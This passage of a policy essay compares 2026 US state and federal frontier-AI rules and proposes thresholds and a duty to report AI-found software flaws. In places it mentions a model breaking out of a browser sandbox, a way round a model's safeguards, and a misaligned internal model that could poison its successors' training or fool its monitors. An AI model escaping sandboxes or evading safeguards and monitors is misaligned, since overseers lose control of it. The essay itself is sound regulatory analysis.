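New York's reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe, which makes the requirement less like a licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

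The office has more discretion than its Californian counterpart. Developers need its agreement to use an alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can consider additional reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section.

### Illinois's SB 315

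Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act has the same thresholds and incident definition as the other two states' laws and permits the same redactions. It also requires audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) called a significant step beyond the other two states.

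Its duties start in two stages. From 1 January 2027, developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, and large developers must file an ownership statement every year. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, as do the audits. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, but go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The penalties are the same as New York's, and the whistleblower protections resemble California's.

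From 2028, Halden must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents Halden has published. Halden may, however, require the auditor to read sensitive material at Halden's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must cover whether Halden substantially complied, where it materially deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Halden then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

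The auditor checks whether Halden complied with the law, which largely means whether it followed its own framework. An auditor could find that Halden had complied fully even if the framework's thresholds were far too high. State officials may not learn much more than the public does, because the act entitles them to the report with Halden's redactions. Still, only Illinois requires an outsider to compare a developer's private records with its public claims.

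| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Who receives it (except in imminent danger) | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
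| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### The federal review of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs federal agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking skills. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners",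 and can work with the government to choose those partners. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may happen long before any public release. This suits a staged launch like Project Glasswing but does not cover early internal use. If the scheme had existed in the spring, and Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement, the review could have started on 8 March at the earliest. By then Anthropic had been using the model internally for 12 days.

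Under section 3(c) of the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers could target the federal systems that hold sensitive details about the models. The order separately sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which is also voluntary.

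That summer, the government's role looked less voluntary than it does in the order. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security-research group disclose.io, reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of vetted partners from 26 June "at the government's request". The White House cleared a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. The government had already forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model after Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. It also placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and lifted them after about two and a half weeks.

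In both cases, as the bulletin points out, officials used executive discretion instead of a statute or a public consultation. This strengthens the argument for legislation, even for people who dislike regulation. A company that receives an informal request can't point to a threshold, a deadline or a right of appeal, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike. In September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could draw on it.

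### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company has now agreed to the following schedule, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

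- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If a company takes that seriously, its controls should cover a model that breaks out of a test. The state laws often would not treat such a breakout as an incident.

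Stan points out that the December schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't specify what they must examine, how independent they must be, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. Illinois's law settles all of these questions. However, the accord brings in auditors a year before Illinois does. It covers Meta, which was not on the April list of signatories to the EU's Code, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which were. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the commitments legal force, so they may not stay voluntary.

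### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with federal law. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* would pre-empt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft for comment on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

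The federal duties that would replace them are similar. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and "catastrophic risk" would again mean more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The maximum penalty would be far higher, at $1 million per day. Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new standards. But Roll Call found that the bill makes no distinction between federalising a law and pre-empting it. The line between development and deployment could also cause problems, because SB 53 regulates both. Its framework covers models that a company uses only internally, while its transparency report is due on release.

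Supporters argue that a single national rule would be clearer for developers and protect innovation. Trahan's office adds that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. Critics usually complain that state laws form a "patchwork", the word Levi and colleagues use. DLA Piper (2026) instead described the California and New York laws as an emerging "de facto national standard".

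The second description fits the current laws better. The definitions match, and a developer that meets New York's deadline and passes Illinois's audit has done nearly everything California requires. For now, the extra burden is mostly duplicate paperwork. Halden, for example, would have to report its March incident to authorities in three states, on two deadlines. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if a fourth state set different thresholds or defined an incident differently.

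Opponents worry that pre-emption would limit what states can do. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He argued that states have protected people while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it pre-empts. The three-year limit partly addresses these concerns, but three years is a long time in AI. SB 53 had been law for only about six months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

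Congress could reduce the duplication without overriding state law. All three state laws already let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, once a state agency has recognised it. This option covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but it covers the whole act in Illinois, provided that the federal rule also requires independent audits. A federal law at least as strict as the state laws could therefore give developers something close to a single standard, and states could still set stricter rules.

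Whether Congress will act is uncertain. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the current patchwork of laws to remain after the November 2026 midterm elections, but says the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Two assessments of the state laws

The harm from pre-emption depends partly on how well the state laws work, and only California's has been in force long enough to have a record. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents California's SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then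 use that evidence to write better laws.

John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both reports favour making companies disclose what they do before prescribing how they should do it. Bailey stresses that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments, while the Carnegie report gives more weight to verification. Its contributors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Members of the writing group have since joined Anthropic and the California office that receives the incident reports, which gives them a stake in these policies.

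SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. The Office of Emergency Services can read incident reports and risk summaries, and the Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement. But the law gives neither of them explicit power to test a model, and it doesn't require an audit. Illinois will fill part of this gap in 2028. Until then, if a developer's published account of its safety work is inaccurate, the state will probably find out from a whistleblower or after something has gone wrong.

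### What is binding and what is voluntary

Reporting duties are the most firmly established of the three kinds of rule. Under the state laws, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must also submit summaries of their internal-use assessments. Public testing protocols are not binding anywhere in the United States. Large developers must publish frameworks and summaries of results, but not a procedure that others could repeat. Risk tiers are binding only in a limited sense. The states use computing power and revenue to determine which developers have duties, and each developer sets its own capability thresholds, which it must then follow. The federal 30-day review, auditors and minimum controls are formally voluntary.

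None of the three state laws requires a developer to report flaws that its model finds in other people's software, and neither the executive order nor the accord's December schedule adds such a duty. If Halden's model finds the flaw in Larder during a test in San Francisco, and nobody gets hurt, Halden can lawfully say nothing to the two volunteers.

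## Deciding which models are covered and from when

Drafters can define which models a law covers by the computing power used in training, by what the model can do, by the size of the company, or by letting an authority name the models it is concerned about. The laws already in force mix these methods. The EU combines a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations with designation by an authority, while the three US states combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test.

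When a rule begins to apply to a model matters about as much as which models it covers. If Mythos Preview had met a rule's criteria but the rule applied only from general release, it would never have applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not plan a general release.

### Working out training compute

Compute is attractive to legislators because a company knows the number before it knows almost anything else about its model. The usual estimate is:

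C = 6ND

C is the number of operations. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each piece of text. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given piece. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

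Suppose Halden plans a model with 100 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25

That is just over the EU's line, and Halden would be just under it with 16 trillion tokens. It would need about 300 billion active parameters and 56 trillion tokens to reach California's line. The formula covers only pretraining, the main training run. Developers then improve the model through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets rewarded for good answers. Halden has to add the computing used for this further training separately.

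Compute has become a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. Anthropic seems to have expected its models to use more compute than this. In a March 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger.

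California's threshold was meant to capture frontier models, but it now misses a good part of them, at least at one leading company. "Most" is imprecise, though, and a commenter on backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute than the threshold. Anthropic also needs only one model above 10^26 to count as a frontier developer in California. But the law's transparency reports and incident definitions concern frontier models, so the law can cover the company without covering many of its models.

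According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that relying on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This is hard to check because the big laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

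David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has criticised the lower threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his complaint that a bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the leading models were at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argued that the costs would favour the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

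His figure for the frontier does not fit what Anthropic has now disclosed about its own models, although other companies may well use more. His worry about start-ups is more credible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the same money buys more computing every year. How much this matters depends on what a company must do once it crosses the threshold, since an annual audit might hurt a start-up but a one-page notification would hardly do so.

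### Fine-tuned and derived models

People usually make a new model by training an existing one further, or by using a large model to generate training data for a small one. A rule based on compute therefore has to specify whose operations count.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). California's SB 53 counts computing for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, but it does not mention synthetic data. A company could therefore use a lot of computing to generate training data with a large model, train a small model on that data and, in California, arguably count only the small model's own training.

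It is harder to decide how to treat a change made by another company. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and spends another 2 × 10^25 on making it better at hacking. The total is 1.1 × 10^26. The start-up becomes a frontier developer if California counts the original run, but remains far below the threshold if only its own operations count. The text supports either reading, though the second seems more natural for a law about companies that train models. The question will probably come up in New York and Illinois too, since their definitions match California's.

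The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough test: somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The start-up used about 22%, so it would not take on those duties. The test protects small companies that adapt large models, and most of them deserve the protection. But a modification below the threshold can still produce a dangerous model without making anyone new responsible for it.

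### Company size and designation

Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue threshold spares students and small firms heavy paperwork. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so it would escape the heaviest duties in all three states however capable its model was. The EU has no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk. Instead, the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) says that small and medium-sized companies may comply in simpler ways and may be exempt from some reporting. That is probably the better use of company size, because it changes how much a company must write without changing whether its model is covered.

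Designation instead has an official decide whether a particular model is covered. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. Designation can cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But the authority has to know that the model exists, and it usually learns of an unreleased model from the developer. Designation also leaves room for unexplained discretion of the kind Washington exercised in the summer of 2026, so the power needs published criteria and a way to appeal.

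Numerical thresholds in a statute go out of date, whichever method is used. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions California still faces.

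### Capability tiers as developers use them

Instead of relying on these proxies, a framework could cover models based on what they can do. Developers already assess capabilities under their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached a rating of Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the rating on the model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), notes that a Critical model, unlike a High one, needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

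The evidence for the classification was fairly concrete. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working exploits. *Policy Pulse* adds that the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. None of this depends on knowing how many operations went into training, so a tier like this would apply to a small, efficient model as readily as to a huge one.

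Still, OpenAI defined Critical, chose the tests, ran or commissioned them and announced the result. As with the tiers in the EU's Code, a competitor could set its own threshold much higher. OpenAI's rating did bind it to stronger safeguards, which is some evidence that a company will apply its own threshold when it is inconvenient. But a Critical rating may also be good advertising to security teams, and two months later OpenAI launched *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for trusted defenders.

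A case at Anthropic shows that a company's own threshold can be hard to apply even when the company acts in good faith. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to have in future and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

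Zinner notes that both can be true, because the filing is about the company's trajectory and the system card is about one model. But if a law attached duties to "reaching a capability threshold in the developer's framework", a lawyer could argue either way about whether those duties began on 10 November. A statutory tier has to specify whether it applies to a model or to a company, and whether a forecast is enough to trigger it.

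Outsiders can examine a developer's internal work, but only to a point. The evaluation group METR studied AI R&D acceleration inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is only a limited improvement.

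The remedy is to have a regulator define the tiers instead of the developer. The regulator can publish them and name who decides whether a model has reached one. The voluntary federal review in the United States names who decides, but its benchmark is classified, so a developer cannot know the threshold in advance.

### When duties should begin

**Training** is the earliest possible start, and the EU's notification duty can already begin then. Farrell argues that the AI Act as a whole applies from pretraining for any model the developer plans to put on the EU market. An early start gives the regulator time to prepare, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and the company may abandon it. At this stage, a drafter can sensibly ask for little more than a name, an estimate of compute and an expected date.

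**Internal use** is an important moment because developers now use their best models to build the next ones. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could distort safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successors' training data, even if it is never released.

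A company's internal models can be much more capable than the ones it sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts from Kaplan that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A rule that applies only from release would not cover the company's most capable model.

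"Internal use" needs a careful definition, or it will cover an engineer using an unfinished model to edit an email. Charnock and colleagues define it by task, counting a model if it does "privileged" work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Many earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under those, a developer could end its internal-use duties by selling the model, even if the model kept writing the training code for its successor.

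California calls for regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the EU's Code calls for an account of how a model has been used in development, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what information to disclose. Their own list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some of its questions are hard to answer vaguely, such as how long the model usually works without a person steering it (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

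Companies have reasons to dislike such questions. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing towards internal work could reveal a secret project or push competitors to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would publish only high-level summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, and they concede that this cannot fully protect a company whose practices look bad. Nobody has yet run the whole scheme they propose, but parts of it look workable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on OpenAI's internal deployment of the model.

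The reporting deadline determines whether the regulator receives this information in time. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If reports were due only every 90 days, counted from the start of internal use on 24 February, the first report on Mythos Preview would have been due on 25 May, nearly seven weeks after the public announcement. A report due 14 days after privileged use began would have reached the regulator by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

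**Release to selected partners** is where the EU's position is least certain. Many duties under the AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The definition does not require the model to be available to everyone. Anthropic would probably meet it by giving Mythos Preview to a single company in France for use in its business. But the partners named at the launch were mostly American, and the larger international group joined only in June, so it is unclear whether the model was on the EU market before then.

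Farrell's argument does not quite settle the question, because it depends on a plan to release the model in the EU, and Anthropic had no formal plan for a general release. A duty that depends on a company's intentions is also easy to avoid and hard to prove. A better argument comes from recital 97 of the AI Act, which exempts some models used for purely internal processes but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so a court could read the Act either way.

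A new law can avoid the problem by defining release as the first access by anyone outside the company, with an exception for evaluators, who need the model earlier to test it. Restricted releases can now be large. When Google limited its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber model to "trusted defenders" in September, it said it was working with more than 650 partners, according to *Policy Pulse*. At that scale, unauthorized access through stolen passwords or careless employees is a serious possibility, and it would be odd to treat the model as unreleased.

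**General release** is the easiest date to prove, but it is also the latest option, and a capable model may already have been in use for months by then. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that developers can act sooner. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said weeks before the launch that preliminary tests pointed to a possible Critical rating. A duty to report that finding when it first appeared would have required only information OpenAI already had.

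### A combined rule

These methods work better together, because compute is cheap to check but imprecise and capability is what matters but expensive to test. A reasonable draft might read like this:

1. A developer notifies the regulator once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations in total, including training after pretraining and the generation of synthetic data.
2. Before privileged internal use, the developer runs a standard capability test that the regulator has chosen.
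3. If the model reaches the published tier, heavier duties begin, such as incident reporting, outside evaluation and stronger security. They apply before anyone outside the company gets access.
4. The regulator can order the same test for a model below the compute line if it has evidence that the model is dangerous.

The low threshold addresses Kaplan's disclosure. The capability test addresses much of Sacks's complaint, because a start-up with a harmless model would file a notification, run one test and have nothing more to do. The test still costs money, so a drafter might let small companies use a public testing body. The table uses invented models to compare the rule with California's threshold.

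| Model | Training compute | Can it write working exploits? | Under a 10^26 line | Under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large firm's translation model | 2 × 10^26 | No | Covered | Notification and one test |
| Halden's coding model | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| A small laboratory's efficient coding model | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Not covered | Missed, unless the regulator finds out about it |
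| A stranger's modified copy of a downloadable model | 6 × 10^25, plus 10^23 for the changes | Yes, after the changes | Not covered | Original developer covered; the stranger probably missed |

The rule fails for **open-weight models** (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) after release. Even if the developer meets every notification and testing requirement, someone else can remove the safeguards the next day on a rented computer, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The heavier duties also require a developer to be able to monitor users, restrict access and withdraw the model, none of which it can do once it has released the model for download.

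In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six or seven months behind the closed frontier. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year before something similar is free to download. People can patch a great deal in that time, but the restriction does not provide lasting control. The most useful change is to require the capability test before the developer publishes the weights, on a version with its safeguards removed, because attackers will end up with that version. This would do little about a developer abroad that ignores the law.

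**Models improved after training** cause a different failure, because their earlier test results go out of date. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets out examples from Kaplan's response to OpenAI. They use "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which this loss does not measure.

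Those figures were part of an argument about a different threshold. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objected that developers could change a model's loss by training or measuring it differently, and that a cap might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A threshold that counted only pretraining compute would also give developers an incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning.

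Counting all training compute helps only somewhat. Suppose a model finishes pretraining at 9 × 10^24 operations and Halden adds 5 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^24, still under the notification line, although the extra training may have taken the model from mediocre to good at hacking. Other improvements involve no training. Charnock and colleagues point out that letting a model compute for longer on each problem can raise its effective capability far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Better tools can have a similar effect, and a customer may supply them.

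The lighter tests in the EU's Code are a partial answer. Samwald and colleagues list events that can prompt one, including more training, wider access, more computing during use and new tools. A binding rule could require retesting after any substantial further training, after a large increase in the computing available per task, and in any case every few months. The regulator would also need to be told when an outside user gets much better performance from a model than the developer did in testing.

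## Writing a duty to report software flaws that AI finds

No law described so far would make Halden tell Larder's two volunteers about the flaw that its model found. The federal bills don't obviously require this either, since they deal mainly with safety frameworks, dangerous capabilities and the power to block a release. Anyone who wants a general duty to report flaws that AI finds in other people's software will have to write most of it from scratch.

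The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, made the most specific outside proposal in an April 2026 paper summarised by *Policy Pulse*. It called for a machine-readable format for flaws found by AI, a faster track for reports that come with a working exploit, and a safe harbour that expressly covers research with AI. These changes would make reporting easier but wouldn't oblige anyone to report. In the summer of 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, was working on a disclosure framework for sensitive AI findings.

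### Who must report

AI developers are the easiest group to place under a reporting duty because there are few of them, they employ security teams, and the best known already have disclosure policies. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each cover only flaws the company itself discovers, which for OpenAI includes flaws in software it uses internally. If a bank uses either company's model to find a flaw, neither policy applies. As access to these models widens, customers will probably find most of the flaws.

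A duty on every user would be too broad. It would apply to Ana, who works unpaid on her own laptop, and she might respond by giving up or keeping quiet about what she finds. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce.

The duty should probably fall on the organisation that confirms the flaw, whether that is the developer, a business customer or an evaluator, because it has the facts a maintainer needs. Individuals could get the same legal protection for reporting without being required to report.

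A drafter could also make developers watch for flaws that their customers find. Halden would then have to read its customers' code and sessions, which many of them pay to keep private, and it would build up a large collection of unfixed flaws in other people's software. A lighter rule would require Halden's product to draft a report whenever it confirms a flaw in someone else's code, and leave the customer to send it.

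### Contracts that forbid sharing

A customer can report a flaw only if its contract allows it, and the first Project Glasswing contracts did not let partners share findings outside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets for attackers if their involvement became known.

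Anthropic loosened its terms in May 2026 to let partners disclose their participation and share findings, tools and code at their discretion. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says the permitted recipients include security teams at other firms, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners still can't publish a working exploit before anyone has had time to write a patch.

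The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately objected to findings staying inside a programme that excluded most of them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, and urged competitors such as OpenAI to take the same approach.

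The new terms permit sharing but don't require it, and Anthropic could tighten them again. A statute could make Gottheimer's principle permanent by cancelling any contract term that stops someone from reporting a flaw to its maintainer or a coordinator. The statute could also let partners report through a coordinator that withholds their names, to address their original worry.

### Suspected, confirmed or exploitable

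If mere suspicion triggered the duty, maintainers would receive more reports than they could handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. That rate gives only limited support for using suspicion as the trigger. Anthropic gives priority to the more serious findings, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

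A duty to report that applied only once the finder had a working exploit would produce fewer but more convincing reports. However, the finder would not have to warn anyone until it had built a tool for attack, and a company that preferred to stay silent could avoid the duty by leaving the exploit unfinished.

That leaves confirmation, meaning that someone has reproduced the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI normally have a person check a finding before they report it, but a law shouldn't require this. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. Security specialists disagree about whether people are still needed to validate findings. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that worries about validation are "probably a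 bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from nonsense. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that validation and fixing are still largely human work.

Both could be right about Larder. An automated test can open the false photograph and record the crash as reliably as a person can, but it takes more judgement to decide whether an attacker could use the crash to take over a phone. A sensible rule would accept confirmation by a person or a machine and require the report to state which.

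If the duty to report begins only when a flaw is confirmed, a company can avoid it by never checking its candidates. The law therefore needs a deadline for checking those that the model rates as serious. Anthropic's figures suggest that such ratings are good enough for this purpose. Claude's severity ratings matched the outside firms' exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases. Claude did much worse at the top of the scale, where the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings and called most of the others "high". Halden can use the model's ratings to choose what to check first, but how fast the volunteers must work shouldn't depend on them.

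### What the report contains

OpenAI's reports typically describe the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic labels its reports as coming from AI and, where it can, adds a possible patch, marked to show where the patch came from. A statutory form could combine the two, as in this invented report on Larder:

| Field | Halden's entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Larder, versions 4.0 to 4.7 |
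| Flaw | A photograph with a false size makes Larder write past the end of its memory |
| Likely harm | An attacker could take over a phone that opens the photograph |
| How to reproduce it | A sample photograph that crashes Larder, with instructions |
| Who found and checked it | Halden's model found it; an automated test reproduced the crash; an engineer reviewed the likely harm |
| Possible fix | Six lines of code from the model, which nobody outside Halden has reviewed |
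| Who else knows | Nobody outside Halden; no sign of attacks |
| Contact | A named engineer, who has two more findings waiting and asks when to send them |

The sample photograph is enough to prove that the flaw exists. Halden should keep the full exploit to itself unless the volunteers ask for it, because a volunteer's email account may be easier to break into than Halden's network. If every developer used the same machine-readable fields, the volunteers could also see immediately when two companies had reported the same flaw.

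### Who receives it

Reports should go to the maintainer first, since nobody else can fix the original code. If the maintainer doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, a coordinator can take over. Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator after 15 days without a response. OpenAI sets no such period but reserves the right to tell emergency response teams, CISA or the public without the maintainer's consent.

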